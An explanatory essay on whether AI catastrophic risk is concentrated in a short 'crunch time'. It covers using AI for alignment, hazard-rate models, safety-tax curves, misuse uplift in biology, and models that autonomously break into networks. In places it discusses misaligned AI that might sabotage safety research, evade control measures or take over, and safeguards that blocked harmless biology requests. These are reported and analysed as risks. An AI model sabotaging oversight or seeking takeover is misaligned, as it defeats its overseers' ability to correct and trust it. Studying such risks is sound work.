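# Objections that AI catastrophic risk is not concentrated in a single window

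## The idea of crunch time and what it assumes

In debates about AI safety, crunch time is the short period when AI is automating AI research but is not yet uncontrollably powerful. Many people who work on AI safety expect the danger of an AI catastrophe to peak in that period, which might last a few months or a few years. Others think this picture leaves out too much. A terrorist might get all the help they need from a much weaker system, and people might lose their say in the economy and the state gradually over decades. This disagreement about timing affects what people should build first, when they should work hardest and when they should spend their money.

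Crunch time rests on an idea from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). "Intelligence explosion" now means a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Forecasters usually place its start near human-level AI, which can do roughly all the intellectual work of human experts, though real systems reach that level in some tasks long before others. The *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, reports that AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still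 set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The worry is that alignment, the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers or users want, will fail to keep up with rapid AI progress. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), such an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less, threaten human control over AI systems, and badly weaken the checks on power within and between states and companies.

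### Using AI to make AI safe

Ajeya Cotra set out the crunch-time plan at length in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The interview came out in February 2026 as *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*. Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. She has since joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

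Her account begins with an alarm. Suppose the world learns that AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading AI company. Whatever progress people had expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might then arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. The systems that exist at that moment might not be very dangerous. But the default path from there to uncontrollable superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, might take only about twelve months. (Cotra also mentions windows of two and six years in passing, so twelve months is best read as a working figure.)

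During this interval, the companies would have an enormous new supply of skilled labour, and by default almost all of it would go into making the next AI more capable. Cotra wants as much of it as possible to go to protective work instead. Alignment comes first, because the other work depends on it. Each generation of AI would help to control and align the next. AI could also find and patch security holes in power grids and weapons systems before attackers used AI to find them, and help to detect new pathogens and scale up medical countermeasures. More speculatively, it could help people reason together and reach compromises.

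Cotra grants that using AI to solve the problems AI creates sounds crazy, but she argues that people have used other technologies this way. For example, cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. The deadline makes the case of AI different.

One objection to singling out the intelligence explosion is that people should use AI for safety as soon as it can help. Cotra mostly agrees, but gives two reasons for the emphasis. There may be little time at that point, which favours quick projects over slow ones. And AI that is good at AI research can work on its own weak spots, so a company could direct it to build, say, a system that is good at biodefence. Still, she says that "crunch time isn't 100% a special thing". She describes it as a prediction about when many tasks that were hard to automate will become easier, and is emphatic that nobody should wait for it before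 acting.

Cotra also doesn't offer the plan as an alternative to slowing down. The share of AI labour that goes into improving AI could be anywhere from nearly all to none, which would amount to a pause, and the extra time from slowing down would be used for protective work. Given a clear warning, she would vote to stretch the one-year transition to ten or twenty years. She would rather AI improve gradually than stop for a decade and then jump.

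The leading companies already intend something like this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI built its alignment plan, at least originally, around a human-level automated researcher that would align more powerful systems, and that Google DeepMind expects future AI to improve human oversight or even replace it. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to hand as much of their research as possible to AI over the next two years. So the window may come whether or not the plan for it is convincing.

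The phrase "crunch time" is older than Cotra's plan. By 2021, writers on alignment were using "final crunch time" for the last months or years before transformative AI. They expected most of the useful alignment work to happen then, once researchers could experiment on systems like the ones they feared. They said "final" because others already called the whole century crunch time, but writers soon dropped the word. The early discussion was about human researchers, including what they should have studied beforehand, how quickly they could learn new tools, and whether they would be rested and steady enough to make good decisions.

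Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* described how time near the end differs from earlier time. More powerful models speed up safety research, researchers can see more clearly which systems matter, and governments are attentive. Companies can also make the investment needed to stay safe (the "safety tax", expressed as a share of the investment in capabilities), because the model that needs the work now exists. Stein-Perlman concluded that crunch time is, roughly speaking, more valuable than the time before it, but that this depends on the goal, and that the size of the difference is unclear even for a particular goal.

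### What has to be true for the plan to work

The idea of crunch time assumes that useful AI arrives before uncontrollable AI. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls the gap between them a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. In Cotra's failure case, a system crosses some threshold of generality and becomes wildly superintelligent within days or weeks. Carlsmith also raises the bleaker possibility that there is no gap, because any AI able to help that much could also take over. The width of the gap depends partly on people, though, since better security and monitoring raise the level of capability an AI would need to take over.

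The AI must also do the work honestly, or under conditions that make dishonesty fail. Wiblin suggested that alignment is the most awkward job to give to an untrusted AI. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a misaligned system that might one day want to threaten people with a bioweapon has just as much reason to do bad work on biodefence. She is fairly hopeful about control techniques, which aim to get safe and useful work out of AI systems even if they are misaligned, as long as those systems are not far more capable than people. But checking everything slows the work down, and people who stop checking give the AI the power to take over.

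*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI sabotages the research. The research has to aim at stand-ins for alignment, and its mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) calls relying on automated alignment a "Hail Mary" approach. The argument about hidden errors seems more serious, because it applies even if control techniques work perfectly.

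Then somebody has to notice that the window has opened. Cotra fears that a company far ahead of its rivals would keep its best systems to itself. Published test scores would not settle whether the window had opened, because systems soon reach the top score on each test, and a perfect score on today's tests would not show that a system could take over the world. The clearest signal is that a company is making discoveries faster than before, but that signal comes late and is visible only inside the company. For example, Salvaggio reports that when METR estimated in November 2026 how much AI assistance had sped up Anthropic's progress, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

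People also disagree about when the window begins. On 19 November 2026, Linch (2026) wrote in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the world was in the "early-to-middle stages" of runaway acceleration. Eleven days later, AISI still described people as setting the direction. Cotra's March 2026 post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, put the chance of full automation by the end of that year at 10%, and much higher over the following three to five years. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions. If crunch time starts when AI takes over a good share of AI research, it has probably started. Cotra's twelve-month period starts later, at full or nearly full automation.

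Cotra's plan also requires the window to last at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown, and even that could be too short in practice. A company might spend much of it arguing about whether to redirect its AI. Deep theoretical problems often need several insights in sequence, which limits how much time a hundred AIs working in parallel would save. Factories take time to build. American and Chinese officials would still have to meet, talk and ratify whatever an AI proposed. Cotra says that twelve months is not enough to get everything in order, so on her default forecast the plan needs a slowdown as well.

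Finally, AI systems have to gain abilities in a helpful order. Cotra imagines systems that are brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else, even the safety research that most resembles it. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system is not very threatening. Cotra answered that it might find, through something close to blind search, a training method that produces a general superintelligence. People would then have had six months of warning and no useful help. Wiblin offered a more familiar case, in which a model that can design viruses arrives before one that understands medicine and society well enough to devise countermeasures.

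There is some reason to expect AI abilities to arrive in a bad order, since AI improves fastest where success is quick to check, as in coding. Much safety research looks like ordinary machine-learning work, which Cotra finds reassuring. She is less confident about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. She also expects AI to be better at writing a convincing plan than at running a year-long project with thousands of people and robots.

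Even if all of these conditions hold, the plan could still fail because the companies do not follow through, which Cotra considers the most likely way for it to fail. They have not said what share of their AI labour they would move to safety, and they will be under heavy competitive pressure when the time comes to do so. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put 100 of them on safety. A law could require more, but regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research, and Cotra doubts that governments have people with the technical depth to do that.

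### Three claims that people run together

Someone who accepts the idea of crunch time may believe that risk peaks during the window, that work done then has the most effect, or that people should save resources for it. These are separate claims, and arguments for one often give little support to the others.

The claim about risk concerns the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. This rate depends on whether a catastrophe is dated by the harm or by the point of no return, after which people can no longer realistically prevent a bad outcome. The two can be years apart. For example, a company could irreversibly lose control of its AI during the window, and the resulting deaths could come ten years later, after the window had closed.

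Leverage is how much risk an extra unit of work removes, and it can be highest in the window even when risk is not. For example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% during a one-year window, then rises to 2% a year for the next ten years. Suppose also that a safety programme carried out during the window, while companies and governments are still forming their habits, would halve the later rate, but the same programme begun after the window would cut it by only a tenth. The earlier programme would lower the chance of catastrophe over those ten years from about 18% to about 10%, while the later one would lower it only to about 17%.

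The reverse can happen too. If superintelligence arrived within days, the hazard rate would be enormous, but there would be almost nothing useful to do.

Carlsmith argues for slowing down inside the sweet spot because, if people can restrain AI development for only a limited time, a month of restraint accomplishes more when capable AI is available to make use of it. But he doubts that the total amount of restraint is fixed, since early efforts could build the habits and institutions that make later ones easier. He is also suspicious of promises to race to the brink and slow down at the last moment.

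Besides leverage, holding resources back requires that the money can buy something when the time comes and that the work can start late. A company in the lead might not sell access to its best systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives examples of work that cannot start late, such as agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives and the reform of slow-moving institutions, which are feasible only if people begin before the intelligence explosion. Cotra thinks a large funder should be ready to buy AI labour on a huge scale at crunch time, but she also wants people to start now on stockpiles of protective equipment and on political ideas that take years to become familiar, such as a treaty between the United States and China.

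Four patterns challenge the claim that risk is concentrated in the window, though most of them leave open whether leverage is. In the first, people cause a catastrophe using AI well short of human level, because it gives them enough uplift, meaning a greater ability to cause harm than other available tools would give them. The second is gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and humans slowly and eventually irreversibly lose influence over them. Third, alignment might have to be achieved again for each new generation of AI, so getting through one dangerous transition would not remove the danger from the next. Fourth, AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still lead to power concentration, in which a small group gains control over decisions that others could previously influence or block, and then to lock-in, in which some feature of the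 world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to change.

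## Ways risk can be spread over time

The hazard rate follows a different path over time in each of the four patterns. To compare them, it helps to know how a rate translates into a probability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. The probability is lower than the sum because the catastrophe can happen only once.

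More generally, write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t. In a short interval dt, a world that has survived so far has a chance h(t)dt of catastrophe, so its probability of survival shrinks by that fraction. Repeating this for every interval up to time T gives

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt),

where S(T) is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by T. The integral is the area under the hazard curve, or the cumulative hazard. It can be larger than 1. For example, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The chance of getting through a period depends only on this area, while the shape of the curve determines when the danger comes.

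### Spikes, plateaus, rising curves and repeated peaks

Suppose, purely for illustration, that crunch time lasts two years and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which is a hazard rate of about 5.3% a year, and that the rate then drops to 0.5% a year for 50 years. The cumulative hazard over those 50 years is 50 × 0.005 = 0.25, so a world that survives crunch time still has about a 22% chance of catastrophe (1 − exp(−0.25)). The chance of surviving both periods is 0.9 × 0.78, or about 70%, which makes the total risk about 30%. Two thirds of that risk comes after crunch time, even though the annual hazard rate is then less than a tenth as high.

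Now suppose that the later hazard also starts at 0.5% a year but halves every five years. The cumulative hazard after the window is then about 0.036, which means a world that survives the window faces a further risk of about 3.5%. The total risk is 13%, and three quarters of it falls in the window. Two people who agree on how dangerous the window is could therefore disagree about whether most of the risk lies there.

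Risk could also rise over time. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce the danger. Consumption grows exponentially and the hazard rate is proportional to its logarithm, so the hazard rate rises linearly. Or risk could peak repeatedly, for instance with each new generation of AI. The table compares these possibilities over the 50 years after the window.

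| Hazard after a window with 10% risk | Risk in the next 10 years | Risk over all 50 years | Total, with the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau at 0.5% a year | 5% | 22% | 30% |
| Starts at 0.5% a year, halves every five years | 3% | 3.5% | 13% |
| Rises steadily from zero to 1% a year | 1% | 22% | 30% |
| One peak of 5% every ten years | 5% | 23% | 30% |

Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help distinguish these worlds, since the probability of such a decade is at least 95% in all of them. The rising curve would look safest at first.

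Forecasts can also make a constant risk look concentrated in the early years. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which is about how often AI agents fail at tasks, applies an old result from demography that a mixture of constant hazards looks like a single hazard that falls over time. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to face a risk of 0.1% a year forever or 5% a year forever. Their average forecast for next year is 2.55%. For a year 50 years from now, if the world survives until then, it is about 0.5%, because a world that lasts that long is probably the safer one. The forecast falls by four fifths even though the yearly risk is constant in both cases. So when a forecaster's hazard curve peaks early, part of the peak may come from uncertainty about how dangerous the world is.

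Two kinds of danger help explain why the curves have different shapes. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use. It builds up with every month spent at that level and tends to produce plateaus. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability increases, not how long the increase takes, and tends to produce peaks.

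A longer window can be either safer or more dangerous. Slowing down adds months of state hazard, the risk that builds up with time, and the risky steps still have to be taken, so it only adds risk if safety research achieves nothing. But slowing down can greatly reduce the risk if people learn quickly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies that get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, a shared limit on research stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%.

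The 75% is an illustrative figure from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan counts danger only until AI surpasses human experts in every field, reasoning that an AI still under control at that point might help align its successors. That simplification is reasonable for studying a race, but a model that leaves out later risk cannot be evidence that risk is confined to the window.

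### How much safety each level of AI requires

The hazard rate depends partly on how hard people work to reduce it. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt separates that effort from the underlying problem by asking how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability.

Some problems need to be solved only once. After engineers found fire-resistant materials, they could use them even in much larger buildings. Other problems are ongoing, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack. Most real problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they slightly reduce efficiency every time someone uses them, while computer security has many individual flaws with clean fixes.

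Cotton-Barratt measures safety and capability by the resources that go into them, such as money or months of researchers' time. The ratio of safety resources to capability resources is the safety tax, which can vary as the technology advances. He expects it to begin near zero, because a powerless technology needs few safeguards. Once the technology is mature and nothing important is left to discover, the tax settles at the level needed to run it safely. In between, safety also requires research, so the tax usually peaks. It could also have several peaks, or none above its long-run level.

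Four features of the curve affect how hard it is for companies and governments to keep up. The height of the peak probably matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% would be fairly easy to meet, whereas safety work costing a thousand times as much as capability work would take extraordinary coordination. Suddenness comes next, since after a big jump in capability almost all additional work might have to go into safety for a while. A short peak may be easier to manage than a long one, because people are more willing to make a one-off effort. Finally, the long-run level has to be low enough that competition doesn't eventually lead companies to abandon expensive precautions.

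Safety is also a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt suggests drawing a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept. When people understand a technology well, the curves lie close together, and a modest extra investment makes it much safer. For AI the curves may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

A safety tax curve shows the safety tax required at each level of AI capability. Converting it into a hazard curve, which forecasts risk over time, requires knowing how fast AI moves through those levels and how much people invest in safety. Suppose the peak requires a tax of 10% and companies invest 2%. That shortfall produces a spike in risk if AI passes through the peak in three months, but a plateau if progress stalls there for ten years.

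Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk from AI peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, after AI has passed human level. He thinks early human-level systems have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe by themselves. They would struggle to build an independent power base, and a rogue AI could not easily assemble the computing power for a leading research laboratory in secret. It could instead hide inside an existing AI company, but the company controls the hardware and can look for intruders. Many things could go wrong at this stage, but he expects most to stop short of an existential catastrophe.

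He expects the tax to have fallen again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. It should be possible to design a mind that thinks safely without much supervision, and moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the theory. People will also have had practice with dangerous systems and will have clearer evidence about which designs to avoid.

Cotton-Barratt suggests that capabilities research may get far ahead of safety research during the transition to superintelligence. Before the transition, automation moves at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead of the others. After it, AI can do every kind of research well, and the balance depends mostly on which research people direct their computers to do. During it, AI may be superhuman in some fields and still poor in others. Capabilities research is easier to automate because it has better measures of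 success, while safety research may need philosophical judgement that AI develops late. Safety could get ahead instead, but the chance that it falls behind is enough to make the period dangerous. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about any of these claims.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, crunch time begins before the most dangerous period, and what people do during it can change the peak. Automating safety research early would lower the tax, automating capabilities research first would raise it, and AI that helped governments reach agreements would make a high tax easier to bear. The claim that the tax later falls seems to be the weakest part of the argument. A new method of building AI might make earlier safety techniques obsolete, though he expects some of the broader lessons to carry over. A low tax for alignment also would not by itself prevent power concentration.

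### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself and either learns to manage that power or perishes. The philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, is among those who think humanity is now in such a period. They hold that risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through. Crunch time is a newer version of this hypothesis, in which the worst of the danger lasts a few years instead of a few centuries.

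David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *High risk, low reward* that the second part carries nearly all the weight in the claim that preventing existential catastrophe has astronomical value. He begins with a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

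v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose that people now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

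fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means that the same fractional cut prevents more catastrophes, but each one prevented is followed by a shorter future. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% has the same value as halving it from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it would be worth only one extra century. Thorstad took the model from Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), which described the value it implies as "large, but not overwhelming".

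The result changes if risk falls later. Thorstad considers a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and lower after that. The cut is worth 1.6 centuries like this one if the later risk is 1% a century, 16 if it is 0.1%, and 160 if it is 0.01%. For the cut to be worth this much, the perilous period must also be short. If it lasts 20 centuries instead of two, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, even with a later risk of 0.1%.

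Crunch time easily meets the condition about length, so the argument depends on later risk. If the plateau of 0.5% a year from the earlier example never ended, the risk would be 39% per century, and a civilisation that got through the window could expect only about one and a half more centuries. Even much lower rates are too high for a very long future. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, points out that a risk of one in 10,000 a year leaves about a 10⁻⁴³ chance of surviving another million years.

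Even if risk keeps falling, it may not fall fast enough for permanent survival to be possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the total area under the hazard curve must be finite. The area is finite if the hazard rate halves every five years, but it grows without limit if the rate falls in proportion to 1/t.

Anyone replying to Thorstad therefore has to explain why risk would quickly fall to almost nothing and stay there. They also have to address every large source of danger, since solving alignment does little to reduce total risk if misuse alone keeps the annual risk at 0.5%.

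Thorstad finds the usual explanations for a sharp fall in risk too weak. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has shown how modest gains in foresight or cooperation would cut risk many times over. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord himself puts natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century, and a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could reach those planets too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue from economics that as people get richer, they value survival more and extra consumption less, so they spend more on safety. With this spending, the risk in their model can rise and then fall fast enough for permanent survival, even though new technology always adds danger. But the model assumes a planner who responds sensibly to the danger, while real countries have strong reasons to let others pay to protect everyone.

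The most important argument for the crunch-time view is that AI itself could end the danger, for example by putting a single authority in charge of managing existential risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper, so his objection doesn't refute the crunch-time view. It does show how much a successful transition would have to achieve.

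Defenders also don't need to be certain that later risk will fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% a century and a 90% chance that it stays at 1%. Averaging Thorstad's figures for the two cases gives a value of about 17 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Work that saves the people alive today can also be worth doing whatever happens to the far future, as Thorstad accepts.

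Another of Thorstad's results may matter more for the question of timing. If risk is constant at 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.1v, while cutting every century's risk by 10% is worth about 0.56v. So if the danger persists, lasting protections are worth several times as much as equally strong ones that expire with the window.

### Harm, the point of no return and the best time to act

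The gap between the point of no return and the harm can be much longer than a few years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes a 2002 argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a slow decline might last a long time and still depend on choices made near its beginning. In that case, the decisive period could be short and early, with the harm spread over generations. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes roughly the reverse, in which danger builds gradually as many smaller harms from AI weaken society, until some event triggers a sudden, irreversible collapse.

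For planning, the hazard rate should measure the risk of passing a point of no return in a given period, but harm is much easier to observe. People may not recognize the last chance to reverse a decline until long after it has gone.

The best time to act to prevent a catastrophe may be even earlier. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month transition. But the best time to begin a 12-month pause for safety research is the first month, provided that the findings remain useful for later systems. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the transition, because knowledge gained early reduces risk for the rest of it. If half of that knowledge also loses its value during the transition, the best starting date moves to about month nine. Even then, pausing immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe by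 45 percentage points, compared with 48 for the best date.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when the risk of going too fast is highest and smarter AI can make better use of the extra time. Both positions are coherent, and the choice between them depends largely on how much of today's safety research will still apply to much stronger systems, which nobody has measured. Whether danger ends with the transition matters less for this policy. When Gan keeps the total risk at 75% but moves a quarter of the cumulative hazard to after the transition, a well-timed safety pause still lowers the total by about 54 percentage points, almost the same as before.

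## Misuse of AI systems that fall short of human level

To take over, a misaligned AI would have to plan, gain resources and resist the people trying to stop it. Misuse requires much less of the AI, because a person supplies the goal and can do much of the work. The AI only has to help that person overcome whatever was stopping them, which it might do even if it is poor at running a business or designing its own successor. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, called it a red herring to ask whether Anthropic's hacking-capable model was artificial general intelligence, since AI can cause harm without being that capable.

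Dangerous abilities seem to develop on a different schedule from general ability. In July 2026, Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers. If crunch time begins when AI fully automates AI research, this danger arrived before crunch time.

### The step that stops an attacker

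To cause mass harm, someone has to form the intent and keep to it, know what to do, have the practical skill to do it, get the materials, and get past the defences that would prevent or contain the attack. Most would-be attackers fail at one of these steps. How much uplift an AI gives them depends on whether it helps at the step where they would otherwise fail.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack. Half of them learn enough, 2% of those have the skill, 10% of those get the materials, and half of those get past the defences. The hazard rate is then

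20 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1% a year.

An AI that taught all 20 everything they needed to know would only double this rate, because half could already find it out. An AI that raised the share with enough skill from 2% to 20% would multiply the rate by ten. In general, if a fraction p of attackers already get through a step, removing that step can multiply the risk by at most 1/p.

The multiplication does not account for differences between real attackers. A trained biologist with access to a laboratory may lack only one piece of specialist knowledge, while an amateur lacks nearly everything. The same AI could therefore help a skilled group a great deal and an amateur hardly at all.

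| Step | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | AI changes little directly | AI changes little directly, though cheaper attacks may tempt more people |
| Knowledge | AI can explain and troubleshoot | AI can find weaknesses itself |
| Practical skill | AI can advise, but a person has to do the work by hand | AI can do most of the work |
| Materials | The attacker still needs a laboratory and supplies | The attacker needs little beyond computers and access to a model |
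| Defence | AI can speed up research, but much of the response is physical | AI helps to find and fix flaws, but organisations have to install the fixes |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally, but is highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

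Misuse mostly creates state hazard, because an attacker can try in any month when a sufficiently helpful AI is available and the defences are still weak. The danger can therefore begin well before crunch time and continue through it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial gives the best public evidence on practical skill in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence.

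The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, so comparing the two groups directly tests uplift. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). No single task showed a significant difference across the full group either. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, with 69% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture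 was statistically significant.

But so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. They estimated that AI made success in the core sequence about 1.3 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. If the skill step in the made-up example changed by the same factor, the hazard rate would rise from 1% to 1.3% a year, or to about 2.4% at the top of the range. AI may instead have made the novices perform worse, which would lower the rate.

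The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages, so more of its members might have finished with extra time. The models helped with routine procedures but often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA. Participants who used AI heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used it lightly. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people usually learn by watching someone else.

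The trial covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers provided a working laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to carry out a whole project. A novice working alone would find the work harder. But experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so the models might help them more than they helped these novices. The models are also well over a year old, and AI has improved greatly since. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced systems.

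### Anthropic's decisions about biological weapons

The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but its policy called for them unless it could show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. The company ran a range of tests, including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, according to its *System card* (2025).

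The safeguards used separate AI systems, called classifiers, to monitor conversations and block a narrow class of answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed to prevent long, step-by-step assistance and did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up. It also used more than 100 security controls to make it harder for criminals and other non-state groups to steal the model.

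The later trial doesn't show that this decision was unreasonable, because nobody knew in May what the trial would find, and Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and block some legitimate questions. Still, activating a safeguard shows that a company could not rule out a risk, and is only weak evidence of how much the model would have helped an attacker.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

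A model can fall short of CB-2 and still greatly help some attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) said that the judgement about CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. Well-resourced attackers may be missing only one step, and Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could give them significant uplift if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic has also changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold, which once covered models that could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that a model now has to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, which is strictly harder. The objection seems right. Under the earlier wording, it would have been hard to reconcile Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 with a finding that the model was below the threshold.

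Because of these safeguards, the public can't use all of the underlying model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological and cyber safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made an earlier Fable model block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic kept blocking requests about virology, toxicology and other work that an attacker could also use.

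### AI that can break into computer networks

In a cyberattack, AI can do the practical work as well as give advice. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

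Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack. On the second ability, a combined score from about fifteen sets of tests put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

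The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

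In April, AISI also tested Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

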